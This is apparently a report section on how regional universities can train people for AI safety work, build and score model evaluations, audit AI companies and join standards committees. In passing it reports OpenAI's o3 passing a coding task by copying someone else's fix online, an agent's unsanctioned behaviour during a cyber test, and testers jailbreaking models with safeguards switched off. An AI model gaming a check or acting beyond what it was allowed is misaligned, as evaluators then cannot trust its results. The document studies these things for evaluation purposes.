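ACCESS's *Minority Serving Institution focused NAIRR Pilot Classroom Expansion Conference* lists the meeting for 10 and 11 August 2026 in Portland, Oregon. The meeting was one of six conferences for different types of institution, with historically Black colleges in a separate group. According to the Computing Research Association's *Express Your Interest*, a joint report on all six is due towards the end of 2026.

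The organisers do not appear to have published how many teachers took part, how many courses changed or how many students took those courses. The joint report may include some of these figures, but a course planned in August will hardly have begun.

The project's four goals are all about teaching AI in general, not AI safety. A teacher could use the training to add a class on testing models for bias or weak safeguards, but the goals don't require it. A professor with a heavy teaching load also needs a reason to do the extra work. The Computing Research Association's *Strategies for AI Education Infrastructure to Meet the Needs of Institutions* (2026), which came out of workshops with 17 participants, recommends paying teachers to develop AI courses and counting that work towards promotion.

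### India's laboratories and fellowships

India has planned on a much larger scale. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer to parliament, lists 27 data and AI laboratories that the government would set up with a national training institute in what it calls Tier 2 and Tier 3 cities, those below the largest. Some of these cities, such as Lucknow and Patna, have well over a million people, while others are remote. Ten of the 27 laboratories were planned for the north-eastern states and one for Leh, high in the Himalayas.

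The laboratories are for foundation-level courses in data and AI. The ministry had already built a model laboratory in Delhi and had asked all 36 states and territories to nominate vocational colleges as sites for more.

It also described yearly fellowships for 400 undergraduate and 500 master's students in engineering who work on AI. The ministry did not reserve these for students outside the big cities. It turned to the 50 top-ranked research institutes for doctoral fellowships, and many of these are in or near large cities. The laboratories spread coursework to more places, but a student who takes a first course in Kohima, in the far north-east, might still have to move across the country for a research degree.

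These numbers are plans and yearly allocations from December 2024. They don't show how many people finished a course or found work in AI.

Very little of this is safety training. The ministry listed the laboratories and fellowships under skills, and its projects on bias, privacy and auditing separately under safe and trusted AI. A fellow could choose a safety topic, and a student at NIT Raipur might learn a good deal from that institute's project on bias in medicine. But the ministry described no route from the laboratories to the safety institute or its partner cells.

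### TechAccess

The largest American effort is TechAccess: AI-Ready America, which aims to help people, businesses and local governments use AI. NSF's *TechAccess* (2026) offers up to 56 awards, one for each state and territory and the District of Columbia. Each winner will run a coordination hub (an organising office, not an AI centre like San Francisco) with $1 million a year for three years and possibly a fourth. If all 56 awards are made, the total will be $168 million over three years or $224 million over four.

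NSF also plans to pay a national coordinator up to $5 million a year for up to five years, and expects to spend $5 million to $10 million on each of a series of competitions for new ideas.

NSF wants the state offices to keep a public list of training courses, write a plan for the state, bring colleges and employers together, and give small businesses and local governments practical help installing AI. The offices may also keep a roster of people qualified to give that help. They will do little teaching themselves. A regional university could apply to run its state's office. The funding is the same for Wyoming as for California, which is unusually generous to small states.

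NSF will choose 10 offices in the first round, 20 in the second and the rest in the third. First-round proposals were due in July 2026, and NSF does not appear to have announced any winners. Nobody has been able to measure results yet, and most states will not have an office until well into 2027 or later.

The programme's four goals cover literacy, business use, public services and the workforce, but not AI safety. NSF defines "AI-ready" as being able to understand, apply and create with AI. There is some overlap with safety, because a county that buys an AI system to sort benefit claims ought to test it first, and an adviser from the state office could show it how. But the state would need people who know how to run such tests, and TechAccess does not set out to train them.

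### Do remote fellowships keep people in the region?

In a remote fellowship, a student works from home with a mentor in another city. In joint supervision, a professor at the student's university and a researcher elsewhere, perhaps at a national safety body, supervise the student together. Either arrangement would let a student in South Dakota do a safety project without moving, though it is less clear where the student would go afterwards.

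These arrangements may help keep talent in the region, because training is one of the main reasons young researchers move, and those who settle in a job often stay. The Taulbee figures give this some support. The median department lost two faculty members in 2025, and retirement was the most common reason. Departments also hired 55 people from industry, nearly three times as many as they lost to non-academic jobs, though most did not get tenure-track posts.

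Some programmes, such as NSF's EPSCoR fellowships, are already designed for people who will go home. MIT likewise hosted teachers from South Carolina, West Virginia and Texas, who had jobs to return to, for a week in the summer to learn new ways of teaching AI (MIT, 2026).

Students usually leave the region. A fellowship with a well-known mentor gives them a strong reference and contacts in a hub, where most of the suitable employers are. The study in Education Research Report also found that industry increasingly attracts younger researchers and that more of them end up in large established companies. Professors who become known through a joint project may also get offers from richer universities, and moves between universities are common.

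None of this evidence comes from tracking the fellows themselves. Without such data my guess is worth little, but the pattern suggests that having a job waiting matters most.

A fellowship for a professor with a permanent post probably strengthens the region, while one for a final-year student who has no local employer to join probably helps that student leave. A Kansas graduate who joins CAISI strengthens national safety work, but the university in Kansas still has no safety group. A large employer outside the hubs, such as the testing centre at Binghamton, could give some graduates a reason to stay.

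Joint supervision has a clear advantage over a purely remote fellowship because the professor at home also learns the methods and will still be there to teach the next student. A funder could find out which arrangement works better by recording where fellows live and work after two and five years, and comparing the results with those for applicants who narrowly missed a place.

### What a small group can do with AI coding

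AI systems now do much of the coding in research, which could help small groups a great deal. A professor at Farmington who wanted to send 600 questions to 30 models once needed a capable student to spend weeks writing the software. An AI agent can now produce a working version in a day or less. A lack of doctoral students or programming skill therefore matters less than it did. An agronomist in Iowa who has never written a program could use an agent to build a test of the farming advice chatbots give.

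Someone still has to decide what to ask and check the results. At three minutes per answer, reading all 18,000 answers from a test of that size would take 900 hours. An AI system could grade them all, and the professor could check a random 500 in about 25 hours. If the professor disagreed with 5 percent of those grades, the disagreement rate across all 18,000 would probably be between 3 and 7 percent. That is good enough for comparing average scores but not for finding rare, very dangerous answers, because a sample of 500 might contain none. The professor should also check whether the grader favours models from its own developer.

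Groups in the main AI hubs have the same tools and more money to run them, so a small college that uses these tools may get much more done and still not catch up. The college can offer its agronomist's expertise, which other groups can't easily copy.

The effect on training is more worrying, because students used to learn how tests go wrong by writing and repairing the code themselves. A student who has never done so may not notice that an agent skipped half the questions or used the wrong answer key. Stanford HAI also links the automation of coding to a weaker market for entry-level programmers and an 11 percent fall in computer science enrolment at four-year universities between 2024 and 2025, which could eventually leave fewer students to train.

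The Computing Research Association recommends that colleges distinguish between using AI for guidance and letting it do the thinking. In an evaluation course, a teacher could give students an AI-written test with several deliberate mistakes and grade them on how many they find.

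## Testing AI systems at a regional university

A university with no special access can carry out most of an evaluation itself. It can choose a risk, write questions about it, run them on any commercially available model and judge how far to trust the score. It usually has to stop when the test requires an unreleased model, a model without its safeguards, or material too dangerous to keep on a campus computer.

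In January 2026 CAISI published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to a common kind of test in which software runs and scores a fixed set of tasks. The guide divides the work into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI thinks such tests may particularly suit organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources, as most regional universities are.

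### Choosing a risk and writing the tasks

Suppose an agronomist in Iowa wants to know whether chatbots give farmers dangerous advice. That question is too vague to measure, so the agronomist narrows it to pesticides and writes 400 questions about which products react when mixed and how long to wait before harvest. Each question has a correct answer and a note of which wrong answers could hurt someone. This work requires no special access, but it does require knowing what would put a farmer in hospital. A national safety body is unlikely to employ someone with that knowledge.

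A second expert should then answer the questions without seeing the answer key. GPQA-Diamond, a science test by researchers at New York University, includes only questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

The agronomist also has to decide how many of the questions to publish. Once they are online, a company may train its next model on them, deliberately or not, which will raise the score even if the advice is no better. CAISI keeps some of its tests private for this reason. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. When CAISI evaluated the model in April 2026, using a set of tests that included private ones, it found the model about eight months behind. Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference, since DeepSeek also chose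 which tests to report. But a small group could sensibly publish half its questions and keep the rest private.

Some subjects are much harder to test. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires people who can recognise a dangerous answer and somewhere secure to store it. A test of hacking may need a whole simulated company network. One or two professors working between classes could not build a test like Zero Energy, the hardest hacking test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on it, with help from a security firm and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre.

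### Getting hold of the model

What a university can test depends heavily on the access it has.

| Access | What a tester can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public service, paid by use | Send questions and record the answers | The company controls the version and the safeguards |
| Research credits, such as NAIRR's | The same, at someone else's expense | The same |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Keep one version, look inside it, retrain it | The strongest models are usually closed |
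| Pre-release access under an agreement | Test before the public can use the model, sometimes without safeguards | The company or government chooses the testers and sets the terms |

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how much access matters. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but for the capability tests it had versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off. A university with enough compute could have repeated the tests on GLM-5.2, but not those on the American models if it had only ordinary accounts, because the public versions would have blocked some of the tasks.

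A group that can test only open-weight models sees dangerous abilities somewhat later than one with access to closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an estimate by the AI Security Institute (AISI) that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks. In 2025, AISI had put the gap at six to ten months. Open models are also worth testing in their own right, because anyone who runs one can get around its safeguards.

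Attacking a closed model's safeguards also raises a legal problem. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST listed among the benefits of CAISI's agreements with developers a waiver of the companies' terms of service, which lets CAISI staff jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). A professor has no such waiver and could lose their account halfway through a study, so it would be wise to get the company's written permission first.

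### Who gets closer access

NIST's briefing groups CAISI's partners by type of agreement. Memorandums of understanding with three frontier developers give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, and let CAISI and the developers share results confidentially. CAISI also has memorandums with its British counterpart and the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency.

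NIST names seven partners under research and data agreements: the AI risk evaluators METR and SecureBio, the company Scale AI, the think tanks RAND and CSIS, and the universities Carnegie Mellon and Illinois. It adds "and more" to this list, then cites over 290 organisations that signed the consortium's agreement. Seven partners is equal to about 2 percent of the consortium's membership. The true number of partners is higher because the list is incomplete, but close partners are clearly a small minority.

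Both are large research universities outside the main hubs, unless Pittsburgh counts as a hub. A university in central Illinois can evidently become a testing partner, but we can't infer much from this about whether one in a place like Farmington could.

NIST also describes what CAISI gets from these agreements, such as private benchmarks and company data, but doesn't say that Carnegie Mellon or Illinois gets to test unreleased models. The two universities may supply tests that CAISI runs, which could suit a regional university very well. The agronomist could give CAISI 400 questions without needing access to the model.

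National-security work has conditions beyond NIST's screening of consortium members. CAISI leads a taskforce on AI testing for national security, and every member that NIST lists is a federal body, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. In May 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) cited American reports that the NSA was testing Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic had declined to release publicly. Because universities had no access to the model, they could not check the NSA's findings.

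CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, so a professor would not always need a security clearance. Classified work requires one, and the US government normally clears only citizens, which rules out many doctoral students. Export-control law can also treat sharing some technical information with a foreign student as an export. Research meant for open publication is largely exempt, but a university can lose that exemption if it lets a sponsor block publication. The university's lawyers should therefore read the sponsor's agreement before the professor recruits a team.

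### Running and scoring the test

The agronomist can use much of the same software as the national bodies. CAISI tests AI agents with Inspect, a free tool from the British institute. The tester has to set the model version, the instructions and the budget before starting, because each can change the score. CAISI found, for example, that models scored 5 to 10 percent lower on some mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended.

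CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly. A small group can do the same cheaply. If the group's score on a well-known test is far below everyone else's, the cause is more likely to be its own setup than the model.

Budgets matter most for agents, which can keep working on a task for hours. CAISI allowed up to one million "weighted" tokens for each of 285 hacking exercises, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a discount. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, running all 285 exercises once would cost about $1,000 if the model used its whole budget on output.

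Software can score a multiple-choice answer or check whether a program works, but free-text advice needs a human or AI grader. Even when scoring is automatic, someone should read a sample of the full records. NIST found that OpenAI's o3, when asked to repair some code, had looked up someone else's fix online, which automatic scoring alone would have counted as a success.

Agents can cause more serious problems than cheating. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber test, and in October 2026 it described changes to its security and the work still to be done. A university should not run a hacking test on a machine connected to the campus network. If it can't isolate the agent properly, it should run only question-and-answer tests.

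### How far to trust a score

Suppose a chatbot answers 240 of the 400 pesticide questions correctly, a score of 60 percent. The agronomist wants to know how it would do on similar questions, and a different 400 would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the likely size of that difference, which statisticians call the standard error:

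standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.6 and n = 400, the standard error is √(0.24 / 400), or about 2.45 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95 percent margin, about 4.8 points, so the chatbot's true score probably lies between 55 and 65 percent.

To get a margin of error of 2 percentage points, the agronomist can solve the formula for n, the number of questions: n = 1.96² × 0.24 / 0.02², or about 2,300. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

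| Questions | 95% margin at a score of 60% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 points |
| 400 | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 2,300 | 2.0 points |
| 9,200 | 1.0 point |

A teaching college could write 400 good questions in a summer, but writing 2,300 would be a major project. For many purposes 400 is enough. If a chatbot gets 40 percent of pesticide questions wrong, the difference between a true error rate of 36 percent and one of 44 percent hardly matters to a farmer.

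The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. If the agronomist wrote 40 questions and asked each about ten crops, a chatbot that failed one version of a question would probably fail the other nine. In the worst case, the test would be only as precise as one with 40 independent questions, and the margin of error would be about 15 points. Miller found that allowing for related questions almost doubled the standard error on a real test made up of the same 250 questions in several languages, and tripled it on another.

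Asking each question several times also reduces the margin of error, because a model may answer differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, four answers per question reduce the margin by about 30 percent. Even unlimited repeats would reduce it by only about 42 percent, because they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of possible questions.

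Comparing two chatbots takes more care. If one scores 60 percent and another 55 percent on separate sets of 400 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.8 points, so the 5-point gap could be luck. If both answer the same 400 questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, comparing them question by question reduces the margin. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, it falls to about 4.8 points, and the same gap is just statistically significant. This method needs no extra questions, but people often skip it. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a free statistics library that needs no GPU, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

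A tester also has to decide whether the score should measure accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark or on all questions of that kind. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes between the two. The margins above are for all such questions. If the agronomist cared only about these 400, the only uncertainty would come from inconsistent answers by the model, and the margin would usually be smaller. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the subject as a whole.

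Rare dangers need a different calculation. If a chatbot gives no lethal advice in 400 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 400, or about one answer in 130. If a million farmers each asked one question, as many as 7,500 could get lethal advice. CAISI's private test of malicious hacking requests has the same problem because it contains only 30 questions. A model that refused all 30 might still comply with almost one such request in ten.

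### What repeated runs cost

The pesticide test is cheap to run. Four answers to each of the 400 questions make 1,600 answers. If each is about 1,000 tokens long, a small commercial model at $4.50 per million output tokens would cost around $7, and a leading model might cost several times as much. The main burden is grading, which takes 80 hours at three minutes an answer.

Tests of agents cost far more. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the simulated network, as having no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run cost about $50. A hundred runs at the median price would cost roughly $16,800, or more if a few very long runs pushed the average above the median. The older GPT-6 Astra had a median cost of $429, so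 a hundred runs would cost about $42,900, more than the $40,000 a year that the small evaluation group described earlier had for model access and cloud computing.

These figures exclude staff and the five months spent building the network. A university also couldn't repeat the test with an ordinary account, because the institute used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off.

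A hundred runs would probably not be worth the money anyway. Twelve successes in 12 attempts already suggest a true success rate of at least about 76 percent, and 100 in 100 would raise that to about 96 percent. The extra 88 runs would cost nearly $15,000 and would still test only one network. A tester would learn much more from a second network with different defences.

More runs help when the results are mixed. The AI Security Institute reports that Mythos Preview, the first model to finish one of the institute's earlier networks, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. The institute now offers a free tool, optstop, that repeats tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, which helps groups with little money the most.

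### Reporting the result

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error beside every score, and the number of groups if the questions fall into related groups. To repeat the test, another team would also need to know the model version, dates, instructions and budget. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, so that it could not pick the ones that made the model look worse. A university can do the same by posting its plan online before it starts testing.

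It should also explain what "±" means. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's score on the 285 hacking exercises as 39.3 ± 2.9, which matches one standard error, so the 95 percent margin is about 5.7 points. In CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the "±" beside the overall ratings marks a 95 percent margin. A reader who mistook a standard error for a 95 percent margin would think the result was twice as precise as it was.

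An outside group can publish a test of a public model without anyone's approval, which is one advantage it has. It should still warn the company before publishing a working attack.

### University work that CAISI uses

ExploitBench is the clearest recent example of a test built outside the hubs and used by a national body. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built it around 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. The AI model being tested gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns up to 16 "flags", from crashing the program to running any code on it. The flags show how far the model got, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

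CAISI's other example is only partly a university's work. Arizona State University developed an online cybersecurity platform with "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI selected 285 difficult ones and turned them into a benchmark, CTF-Archive. CAISI published scores on both tests in July 2026:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
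|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview leads clearly on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5's lead on CTF-Archive is less certain, because the gap of 4.9 points is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 7.6 points if the two scores are treated as separate samples. CAISI gives a standard error of only about one point for ExploitBench, which seems small for a test with 41 weaknesses. A model that can run any code has probably earned most of the easier flags too, so the flags are related. Correcting for this would probably widen the margin.

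Neither university needed access to an unreleased model to make these materials. CAISI had that access and ran the tests. Arizona State's contribution is especially encouraging for other universities because CAISI turned the university's collection of exercises into a test and used it in a national evaluation.

Such materials become less useful over time, though. CAISI also uses 55 problems from a mathematics competition at Princeton, and the five models in its July table all scored between 95 and 98 percent on them. A test can't be used to compare models that all get nearly full marks, so a university that wants to stay useful has to keep writing harder tests.

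### Red teaming at Albany and aviation in Wichita

Carnegie Mellon and Arizona State contributed computer security skills, which a hub could also supply. The argument for regional universities is stronger when they have knowledge that others lack, as two consortium members seem to.

The University at Albany, a public research university, launched its Center for Advanced Red Teaming in 2019. Nolan (2024) reports in *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* that the centre had run exercises on four continents for governments and companies. Its director, Brandon Behlendorf, hoped to help make AI red teaming "rigorous, scientific and consistent". The university also offered to write benchmarks for harmful abilities and provide places to test new systems.

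The centre's record before 2024 is evidence that Albany knew how to run red-team exercises, but it doesn't show that the skill transfers to AI. Someone who has spent years studying how attackers plan might well think of scenarios a programmer would miss. But finding a weakness in a language model can also mean trying thousands of slightly different prompts, and CAISI has an automated system for that.

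Nolan's article announced the consortium on the day it launched, so it contains plans rather than results. University at Buffalo's *UB joins federal government-led effort to boost AI safety* (2024) also contains only plans. In it, the university put forward two research groups, one of them specialising in robots and autonomous vehicles. To show that its expertise had made a difference, either university would need something like ExploitBench, a published test, with scores, that somebody else chose to use.

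There is even less evidence for Wichita State, because NIST's member list gives only the name of its aviation institute. But an aviation engineer could write test questions about aircraft maintenance and would know which wrong answers could cause a crash. General AI evaluators and most universities would struggle to do that.

CAISI credits neither Albany nor Wichita State with any of the benchmarks in its GLM-5.2 report. That is weak evidence against them, because the report concentrates on hacking, coding, science and mathematics and was unlikely to include a test of aircraft maintenance. Wichita State's knowledge may be more useful to an airline or an aviation regulator than to CAISI.

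### Could a university be the auditor?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised to announce by then how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

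The reported commitments don't define who counts as an auditor, so they don't appear to rule out a university. Professional auditors are unhappy with the vagueness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest, since Desai's company sells AI assurance and the other writer is also an auditor, but their concern is reasonable because a company that can hire any auditor can choose the cheapest or the most agreeable one.

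*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked several existing evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. A state university in Kansas or Oklahoma has some appeal as an evaluator because it would be harder to portray as tied to that movement. However, it may have ties to the AI companies. OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project, and Nvidia intends to support NSF's regional computing hubs. A university that accepted a company's money or machines would have to disclose that before auditing the company, and perhaps choose between the support and the audit.

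The practical difficulties are greater. An auditor who monitors safety has to be available all year, including when students have exams and professors are on leave. The university would have to protect company secrets, and a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Academics also need to publish, while a company will probably want to keep much of an audit confidential. Few universities could negotiate a contract covering all this by the end of December.

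Much of the testing may not suit academics. A cybersecurity assessment firm can check whether a company follows its own rules as part of its ordinary work, including who can switch off a safeguard and whether anyone recorded it being switched off. Designing a new test of whether a model breaks into systems it should leave alone is research, and a good university could do that better than most auditors.

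An audit firm would most plausibly hold the contract and pay professors to design particular tests or check its statistics. Farmington might supply one chemist for two weeks, whereas a large research university might supply a whole team. The professors should insist on choosing their own questions and being free to publish their methods, even if the company keeps the detailed results private. Otherwise, a company could advertise the university's name without disclosing how the model was tested.

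## Taking part in writing AI standards

Testers and auditors can compare their results only if they agree on what to check and how to report it, and standards put such agreements in writing. A professor at a regional university can comment on an early draft in a few days. Getting a vote is much harder because the university has to join a committee, pay a fee and keep attending meetings. Few American universities seem to do this for AI.

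A standard is different from a government guide. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in defining a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, run the main international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which has produced or is working on dozens of standards.

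### From zero draft to published standard

NIST tries to speed up this work with zero drafts, which are early proposals for standards. It announced the pilot project in March 2025, after people involved in AI standards said they needed some standards urgently and wanted a much wider range of people to help write them. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a 2026 talk by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, includes experts from varied "types/locations" in that range, so part of the project's purpose is to bring in people from outside the usual places.

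NIST offered four topics and chose two, public documentation of models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). TEVV broadly means checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. NIST says the TEVV draft will give organisations a general framework for planning these checks and will not focus on particular test methods.

The TEVV draft has moved slowly. NIST released an outline on 29 July 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). In March 2026 it was still turning the outline and comments into a full text, which it had not published by the end of July. The documentation draft is further along, since NIST published a full text in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September.

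NIST has released a separate guide to designing AI evaluations, the TEVV-Athlon framework, with comments due by 6 October, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the US at ISO. NIST can publish a guide on its own authority, but the zero draft still has several stages to pass.

| Stage | Who can contribute | Who decides |
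|---|---|---|
| NIST writes the zero draft | Anyone, by email | NIST |
| The US committee considers it | Members of the committee | Voting members, subject to their executive board |
| SC 42 considers a new project | National standards bodies | Countries that participate in SC 42 |
| A working group revises the text | Experts from those countries | The group, by consensus |
| Countries vote on the result | National bodies, advised by their own committees | ISO and IEC members, one vote per country |

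The US committee belongs to INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, a private-sector organisation. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* names this committee as the recipient of the finished TEVV text. NIST expects the text to change in later stages, and SC 42 could decline to take it up. In the main vote near the end, a draft normally needs two-thirds of the votes from participating countries, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.

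An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If NIST released a TEVV text in early 2027 and spent a year revising it, the ISO standard would appear around 2031. Many of today's test methods will be out of date by then, which is a good reason to leave them out of the draft.

### Who gets a vote

A university that wants a say in the American position has to join the INCITS committee. Under the rules in INCITS (2021), its representative can attend one meeting before applying. The university gets its vote once it has signed the membership agreement, paid the fee and attended one of the next two meetings.

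A university must attend regularly to keep its vote. If it misses two of three consecutive meetings, it gets a written warning, and if it then misses the next one, it becomes an advisory member, able to attend but not vote. The same applies to ballots that members return between meetings. A professor whose class clashes with the committee's calls could lose the university's vote within one semester, although the university can name alternates to share the seat.

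Each educational institution gets one vote, and INCITS defines an institution as an entity with its own controlling body, such as a board of regents. The University of Maine and its sister campus at Farmington have a single board of trustees, so they would probably share one vote. Only organisations based in the US can help set US positions, but a foreign professor can represent an American university. INCITS proposed rule changes in late 2025, so some of these details may have changed.

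Europe's AI committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, also works through national bodies, but its standards can carry more legal weight. Some are meant to support the EU's AI Act. If the EU has formally accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the law that the standard covers. National bodies choose the experts and cast the votes, and larger countries' votes count for more.

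American universities can't take part in JTC 21 through ANSI, but British universities can through the British Standards Institution (BSI), which stayed in the European standards system after Brexit and generally doesn't charge its committee members. A professor in Leeds can therefore work on both SC 42 and JTC 21 standards through BSI, probably without paying a fee.

### Which universities take part

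INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated member list for the US committee, names 42 organisations. Most are companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and John Deere. Two (about 5 percent) are universities, San José State in the Bay Area and George Mason, a large research university in the Washington suburbs. Universities make up about a fifth of the NIST consortium's list, so they seem much less willing or able to join the committee, which votes, than the consortium.

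The INCITS list is either out of date or incomplete, because it omits Google, which employs the committee's vice-chair. It may also fail to identify some academics, because two entries appear to be surnames and either person could be a professor who joined without a university. But the officers named in INCITS's *AI* also come from companies, not universities. The chair is from CertientAI, the vice-chair from Google, the secretary from Accenture and the international representative from Microsoft.

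Companies have an advantage here because a candidate for office has to submit a statement from their employer accepting the extra work and cost. A company with a product to sell has an obvious reason to sign one, while a university dean would need more persuading.

INCITS's rule against domination by one interest is weak protection for universities. The rule applies to the executive board, which approves the committees' work. Traditionally, no category of member could hold a majority of seats, or more than a third for safety standards. But INCITS puts hardware producers, software producers, companies that make both, service providers and consultants in separate categories, so industry could fill most of the seats without breaking the limit. INCITS has to test for domination only if someone complains in writing.

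There is even less data on comments. NIST publishes submissions but doesn't appear to have published a count by type of organisation. Three responses to the TEVV outline, all dated 12 September, the day of the deadline, came from the technology industry group TechNet (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and a civil rights coalition, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (*Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI*, 2025). They show that groups outside the INCITS committee take part through open comments, but not how many universities did.

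Regional universities are easier to find at IEEE, an engineers' association that writes its own standards. People can sign up online for its AI standards committee as individuals and declare their affiliation. Its listed members include people at the University of Memphis, the University of New Haven in Connecticut, and universities in Colombia and Spain. Professors can join without an institutional membership, which may explain some of the difference, but the list doesn't show how much work each member does.

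### What a seat costs

The best guide to the AI committee's university fee is what INCITS charges for another committee, though the two may differ. INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* lists $2,500 a year for universities and $8,500 for government bodies and for companies with revenue above $10 million.

NIST's own bill suggests the amount is at least in the right range. Federal Compass' *INCITS 2026 Annual Standards Organization Membership* puts it at $50,800 for 2026. Govly's *Sole Source Membership Procurement* (2026) lists what NIST planned to buy for 2027: an executive board seat, nine committee memberships, two "steering committee" memberships (one of them for SC 42) and contributions to future meetings. If the 2026 bill covered the same items, the average was at most about $4,200 per membership.

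A professor's workload depends on how much of SC 42 they try to follow. INCITS's *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups* lists five working groups and seven joint groups with other committees, and one American committee covers them all. NIST contributes to more than a dozen SC 42 projects. A professor working alone would have to choose one or two projects, such as the series on AI testing, which includes two parts on red teaming.

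The estimate below assumes:

- a two-hour committee call every month and 24 working-group calls a year of 90 minutes each
- nine hours a month for reading drafts, writing comments and voting
- two international meetings a year, each taking 50 hours with travel and costing $3,500
- a professor's time at $100 an hour, based on the $180,000 a year implied by the earlier budget and 1,800 working hours
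- the $2,500 university fee

| Yearly cost | Comments only | Committee, online | Committee, with travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | none | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Reading, writing and voting | 20 hours | 108 hours | 108 hours |
| International meetings | none | none | 100 hours |
| **Total time** | **20 hours** | **168 hours** | **268 hours** |
| Value of that time | $2,000 | $16,800 | $26,800 |
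| Fee | none | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Travel | none | none | $7,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$2,000** | **$19,300** | **$36,300** |

The hours are guesses, and someone who edits a standard would spend many more, but time is still clearly the main expense. An active member who doesn't travel spends about four working weeks a year on the work, and one who travels spends nearly seven. Over three years the seat costs about $58,000 without travel or $109,000 with it, before any university overhead. In return, the university gets one of about 40 votes on a committee that helps decide how the US casts its single vote.

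Working groups settle most of a standard's wording by discussion. MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation that takes part in ISO's work, says "standards are made by those in the room." Someone who brings a good paragraph and can defend it may have more influence than several members who only vote.

### Barriers and remedies

Fees are the easiest barrier to lower, but the estimate suggests lowering them would make little difference. Waiving the whole $2,500 would save 13 percent of the cost of taking part online and 7 percent of the cost with travel. INCITS offers full or partial waivers on request but keeps the outcomes of requests confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many universities have received a waiver or whether those universities stayed.

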